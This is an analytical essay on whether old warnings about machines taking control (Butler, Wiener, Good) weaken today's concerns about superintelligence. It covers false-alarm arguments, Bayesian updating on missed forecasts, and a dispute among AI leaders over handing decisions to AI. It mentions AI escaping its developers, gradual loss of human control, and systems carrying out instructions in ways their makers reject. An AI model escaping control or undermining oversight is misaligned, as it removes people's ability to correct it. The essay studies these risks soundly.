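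Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan offer a different approach in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but think the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this leads to superintelligence. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on more open-ended ones. They want to reform institutions and make society more resilient, which they call the most neglected defence.

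Resilience is attractive because a country can improve its hospitals, computer security and emergency services without waiting for its rivals, and the work is useful even if superintelligence never arrives. Scher and colleagues doubt that it would be enough. They think AI will make at least one kind of attack much easier than defending against it, and suggest biological weapons as an example. Even where defence eventually wins, attackers may have the better tools first. Whether resilience is enough depends largely on whether the danger comes as a series of disasters people can learn from or a single loss of control they cannot recover from. Kapoor and colleagues emphasise how slowly people change, which makes a series of disasters more likely for anything that needs people's cooperation. Their argument is less reassuring about a machine that has escaped from its developers and does not need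 anyone to adopt it.

### Who should decide?

Butler's philosopher despised opponents who were content to let machines rule. In November 2026 the heads of AI companies argued in public about whether people should ever let them. Axios's *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (November 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited earlier remarks by Amodei about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, argued for keeping people in charge. Neither named Anthropic, though both compete with it and stood to gain from the contrast.

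Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (November 2026). He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report. The views of some employees do not show what the company intends. Anthropic said it trains its model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight.

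The employees' position has some merit, because if an AI really made better decisions about medical treatment or public spending, people who insisted on deciding for themselves would cause avoidable deaths and waste. Susan Calvin defends the Machines in much the same way in Asimov's story. But before handing over such decisions, people would need good evidence that the AI's decisions were better by their own standards, and a way to change their minds afterwards, and the people in Asimov's story had neither.

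Amodei's distinction makes sense for a single car, since the passenger chooses the destination and can take a taxi if the software disappoints him, but it is harder to apply to a government. Officials might let an AI assess benefit claims, then draft budgets, then recommend sentences to judges, and each time they could truthfully say they had delegated only a task. Anthropic's training might prevent Claude from resisting officials who wanted to take back one of these jobs, but it would not make them want to do so or preserve the skills of the staff who used to do the work.

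## Does a long record of early warnings weaken the present ones?

Both sides in the dispute over superintelligence use the early writers as evidence. Sceptics say that Samuel Butler's and Norbert Wiener's warnings proved false, and they expect the same of today's warnings. Others point out that Butler raised the worry long before any AI company existed.

### The false-alarm argument

Pessimists Archive, a project that collects old panics about new technology, reprints Butler's letter in *A Warning About AI from 1863 (!)* and compares him with Eliezer Yudkowsky. In its introduction, the archive says Butler predicted "hostile creatures", but in the letter he expects machines to treat people kindly. Wiener began his 1960 paper by admitting that Butler's prediction had not come true, then argued that machines had changed. The archive's essay on Wiener, reprinted by Freethink, concludes that his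 prophecies failed as Butler's had, "but this time — like last time — it is different". McKenzie (2023) asks in *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* whether Yudkowsky is another Paul Ehrlich, the zoologist who predicted mass starvation in the 1970s.

Ben Landau-Taylor makes a fuller case in Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026). After the First World War, he writes, authors and politicians across the West expected new weapons to destroy civilisation. In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, told Parliament that air power would wipe out European civilisation in the next war. Later generations feared radioactive fallout, overpopulation, exhausted resources, nuclear winter and global warming. People expected each disaster within twenty or thirty years and then lost interest.

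He finds the same faulty step in every case. Someone shows, usually soundly, that a technology could destroy civilisation if taken to an extreme. Others then assume that this will happen soon, and support the assumption with models whose numbers have little basis. He does not conclude that AI is safe, but thinks each prediction should be tested on its technical merits, and asks readers to insist on an argument with no missing steps.

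That is a fair demand, and a person who knows only that some experts are alarmed has good reason to begin with some doubt, though how much depends on which past cases one counts. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replies that people worried too little about tobacco and leaded petrol. He doubts that anyone has shown false alarms to be more common than neglected dangers, as a sceptic arguing from the record would need to do. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has compared fears about AI to old fears about coffee. But algon33 points out in *The doomers were right* that coffee houses did breed revolutions, as their critics had warned, though algon33 thinks the benefits were worth it.

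Landau-Taylor's own list includes dangers that people acted against. By his account, wealthy countries dealt with pollution by requiring industry to clean up its waste, so people may have avoided the predicted disaster partly because they heeded the warning. Baldwin was also partly right, since bombers did burn cities, though civilisation survived.

No list of past warnings can include a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would be left to write the list. A commenter in *An inflection point for probability estimates of the AI takeoff?*, a 2011 discussion on LessWrong, raised this point about AI but was unsure what followed from it. Humanity's survival so far is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems, though people can still learn from smaller disasters and narrow escapes.

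When someone warns that "this time is different," readers can check whether it is true. Wiener said that machines had begun to learn, and he was right, since Arthur Samuel's checkers program improved with practice, as steam engines never had. A danger that depends on an invention cannot arrive before the invention, so the safe years before it are no reassurance. Astral Codex Ten's *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism* contrasts such dangers with asteroid strikes, which are about as likely in one century as in another, so a thousand years without one is reassuring.

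### Dates and conditions

The sceptics also confuse dated forecasts with conditional warnings. Wiener wrote that Butler's catastrophe would come nearer if machines became "more and more efficient" and worked at a higher psychological level, but he set no date. In *The Machines—Concluded* (Standard Ebooks), the last part of Butler's treatise, those content to be ruled say the change will hardly come in "ten thousand years, or ten times that". The philosopher who fears it asks readers to imagine a hundred thousand years of progress. Only about 150 years have passed since 1872, so even someone who took Butler's satire as a forecast could not yet call it wrong.

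I. J. Good set his forecast for the end of the twentieth century, and Boys Who Cried AI rightly lists it as incorrect. The Living Library's *The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions* credits the site to Patrick Grady. It holds 37 forecasts from 1958 to 2026, some still open. In one, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon said in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Such an archive can test only forecasts with dates, so it is good evidence that experts misjudge timing but almost no evidence about what a superhuman machine would do. Sceptics misjudge timing as well. The Argument reviewed predictions for 2025 and found that people who had relied on their feelings about AI did badly.

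A missed date should lower confidence in the theory behind it, but it need not refute the theory. Suppose that in 1965 someone is 50% confident in a theory of AI progress that gives a 60% chance of an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and that the only rival theory gives no chance of one by then. The first theory therefore gives a 40% chance that 2000 will arrive without the machine, and its rival gives a 100% chance. When that happens, confidence in the first theory should fall to (0.5 × 0.4) ÷ (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1), or about 29%, which is a serious loss for anyone who relied on Good's timing.

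Suppose the same person is 50% confident that ultraintelligent machines would escape control if people built them. By 2000 nobody has built one. If the truth of the warning has no effect on how soon people build such machines, this outcome is equally likely whether the warning is true or false. The calculation is (0.5 × 1) ÷ (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1), so the person's confidence stays at 50%.

Confidence in the warning stays at exactly 50% only while the warning's condition is wholly unmet. Butler's philosopher expected people to lose control gradually, so some signs should appear early. If his warning implied a 10% chance of visible trouble by now and there had been none, confidence in it would fall from 50% to about 47%.

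A missed forecast date can even make the near future look more dangerous. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, discuss searches that may fail, such as waiting for a bus that may never come. The longer the wait, the less likely the bus is to come at all, yet the chance that it comes in the next few minutes can rise. The LessWrong discussion applied this to AI, starting from 90% confidence that somebody would create it between 2000 and 2100, with every year equally likely. The last column of the table below extends the calculation to the following decade.

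| If there is no AI by | Chance of AI by 2100 | Chance of AI in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 90% | 9% |
| 2050 | 82% | 16% |
| 2080 | 64% | 32% |
| 2090 | 47% | 47% |

The result depends heavily on when one expected AI to appear. Under these assumptions, confidence is still 73% if there is no AI by 2070. It would fall to 17% for someone who had thought AI would most likely appear close to 2050.

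The same applies to the argument in *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) that sixty years without an intelligence explosion should make people more sceptical. It should make anyone who expected an explosion as soon as Good did more sceptical, but most of those years are hardly evidence against the view that an explosion would need computers far faster than those of the 1960s.

However, if a quiet period is not evidence against a conditional warning, it is not evidence for it either. Without some idea of when the danger will come, people have little reason to accept a burdensome ban today. Landau-Taylor notes in Palladium that Yudkowsky avoids giving dates, whereas *AI 2027* gives them. In 2025 its forecasters thought 2027 the most likely year for AI to reach the full range of human abilities, though their median estimates ranged from 2028 to 2032. Events could prove their forecast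 wrong within a few years, which makes it more useful to anyone deciding what to do now.

### Stories and religion

Another objection is that the fear comes from fiction and religion rather than engineering. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes expectations about AI as "fundamentally shaped by fiction". Stories influenced many of the people who gave the warnings. Karel Čapek called his robots "golem made with factory mass production", as quoted by the historian Stephen Mihm in the Taipei Times. Turing cited *Erewhon*, and Wiener used the golem and the monkey's paw. Musa Giuliano (2020), in *Echoes of myth and magic in the language of Artificial Intelligence*, repeats a report that several AI researchers, including Marvin Minsky, grew up in families that claimed descent from the rabbi who supposedly made the golem.

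But attitudes to science also changed the stories. Brian Lancaster, a writer on Jewish mysticism whom Musa Giuliano cites, says that golems that serve people or escape their control appear only in later legends, as people began to think differently about modern science. A frightening story may therefore reflect a worry that people already had.

One way to test the objection is to remove the story from each warning and see whether an argument remains. Wiener's warning would lose the monkey's paw but keep his example of a machine trained on war games, and Good's argument about machines that design better machines never relied on a story. Little would remain of the novels that, according to Mihm, Reginald Colebrooke Reade wrote in the late 1880s, in which a locomotive becomes conscious and leads the other machines in a revolt. Stories like these can still distort people's judgement, because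 a revolt is easier to picture than a gradual loss of control.

Landau-Taylor compares the psychological effects of these fears to those of Christian movements that expected the Last Judgement, though he notes that those movements looked forward to a paradise. The comparison is therefore at least as awkward for optimists. *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) describes a dream, familiar from Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, in which technology frees the mind from the body. Anyone who rejects the warnings because they resemble religion should reject such promises for the same reason. Musa Giuliano more sensibly treats the old stories as a reason to join the discussion about where AI is going.

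### The return of Butler's letter

On 8 January 2025 Peter Wildeford, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, shared Butler's letter on X, commenting that "the question of pausing or stopping AI is over 161 years old" (quoted in TechSpot). Six days later, *In 1863, Samuel Butler Predicted AI Would Rise* (Hale, 2025) reported that the letter was circulating again and credited Butler with "unnerving accuracy". Others had revived it earlier, including The Marginalian (2022), which connected it with the algorithms that choose what culture people see.

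Hale's praise is premature because machines have not taken over, and the sceptics' verdict of failure is equally premature. Wildeford's comment is also slightly imprecise, since Butler was writing about steam engines and watches, and not entirely seriously.

Some readers may conclude, though Wildeford did not, that the worry cannot be the AI companies' marketing because it is older than they are. The letter does show that the companies did not invent the fear. In 1960 a computer company had an interest in denying the danger, and IBM's experts did deny it.

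A company can profit from a fear it did not invent. El Louadi argues that talk of extinction lets the largest firms pose as the only credible guardians of safety, and distracts people from unemployment and the concentration of power. Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, thinks the main effect of the warnings has been to make AI companies far more powerful than they deserve to be. Landau-Taylor adds that Yudkowsky's predictions inspired Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Dario Amodei and others to create the laboratories now building the technology. If so, the warnings helped these companies even though they came before them. That is a good reason to check the companies' claims about the danger, but it is not evidence that the danger is unreal.

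The argument's age is weak evidence either way. An argument may last because nobody can refute it or because nobody can test it. For most of the time since 1863, no machine could make important decisions about people, so nobody could properly test Butler's claim that such machines would come to rule.

### What present systems can show

Present AI systems make some tests possible, but people need to decide beforehand what each result would mean. Joe Carlsmith observes that many people become much more worried about AI when they try an impressive new model such as GPT-4. This makes sense if they had not expected AI to improve so quickly, but anyone who had expected it has learned much less.

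The test of Good's argument is whether AI shortens the time needed to build better AI. El Louadi reports that annual spending on research and development rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion by 2025, while yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6. He asks the right question, but MMLU is a poor measure because scores cannot exceed 100%, so gains must shrink as models get close to it. His evidence also stops in November 2025, and Anthropic has since reported that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code in September 2026. That figure does not establish an intelligence explosion, because it does not measure how much sooner the next model arrives. A more informative test would give similar teams the same computing power and compare how long they take to make the same improvement with and without AI.

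The useful evidence on Wiener's warning is how often systems carry out instructions in ways their makers would reject, and how soon anybody notices. OpenAI's July 2026 incident supports the warning, especially since the company was slow to notice. A steady fall in such failures as systems became more capable would count against it. El Louadi says rates of catastrophic failure have already fallen by orders of magnitude, but gives no figures. A hospital or tax office could test the dependence argument by switching off an AI system for a week and recording which jobs its staff could no longer do.

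Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, examine the hypothesis that a machine pursuing virtually any goal to the extreme would cause human extinction. They take no position on whether it is true. They set out conditions a formal model must meet to help evaluate the arguments for it, and suggest that current scientific methods might be unable to detect the danger even if it is real. If they are right, good behaviour by today's systems is weak evidence about far more capable ones. But someone who dismisses every reassuring result on these grounds should be able to name a result that would change their mind. Good applied a similar rule to religion and, according to Gizmodo, gave the existence of God a small probability instead of zero so that new evidence could still change his view.
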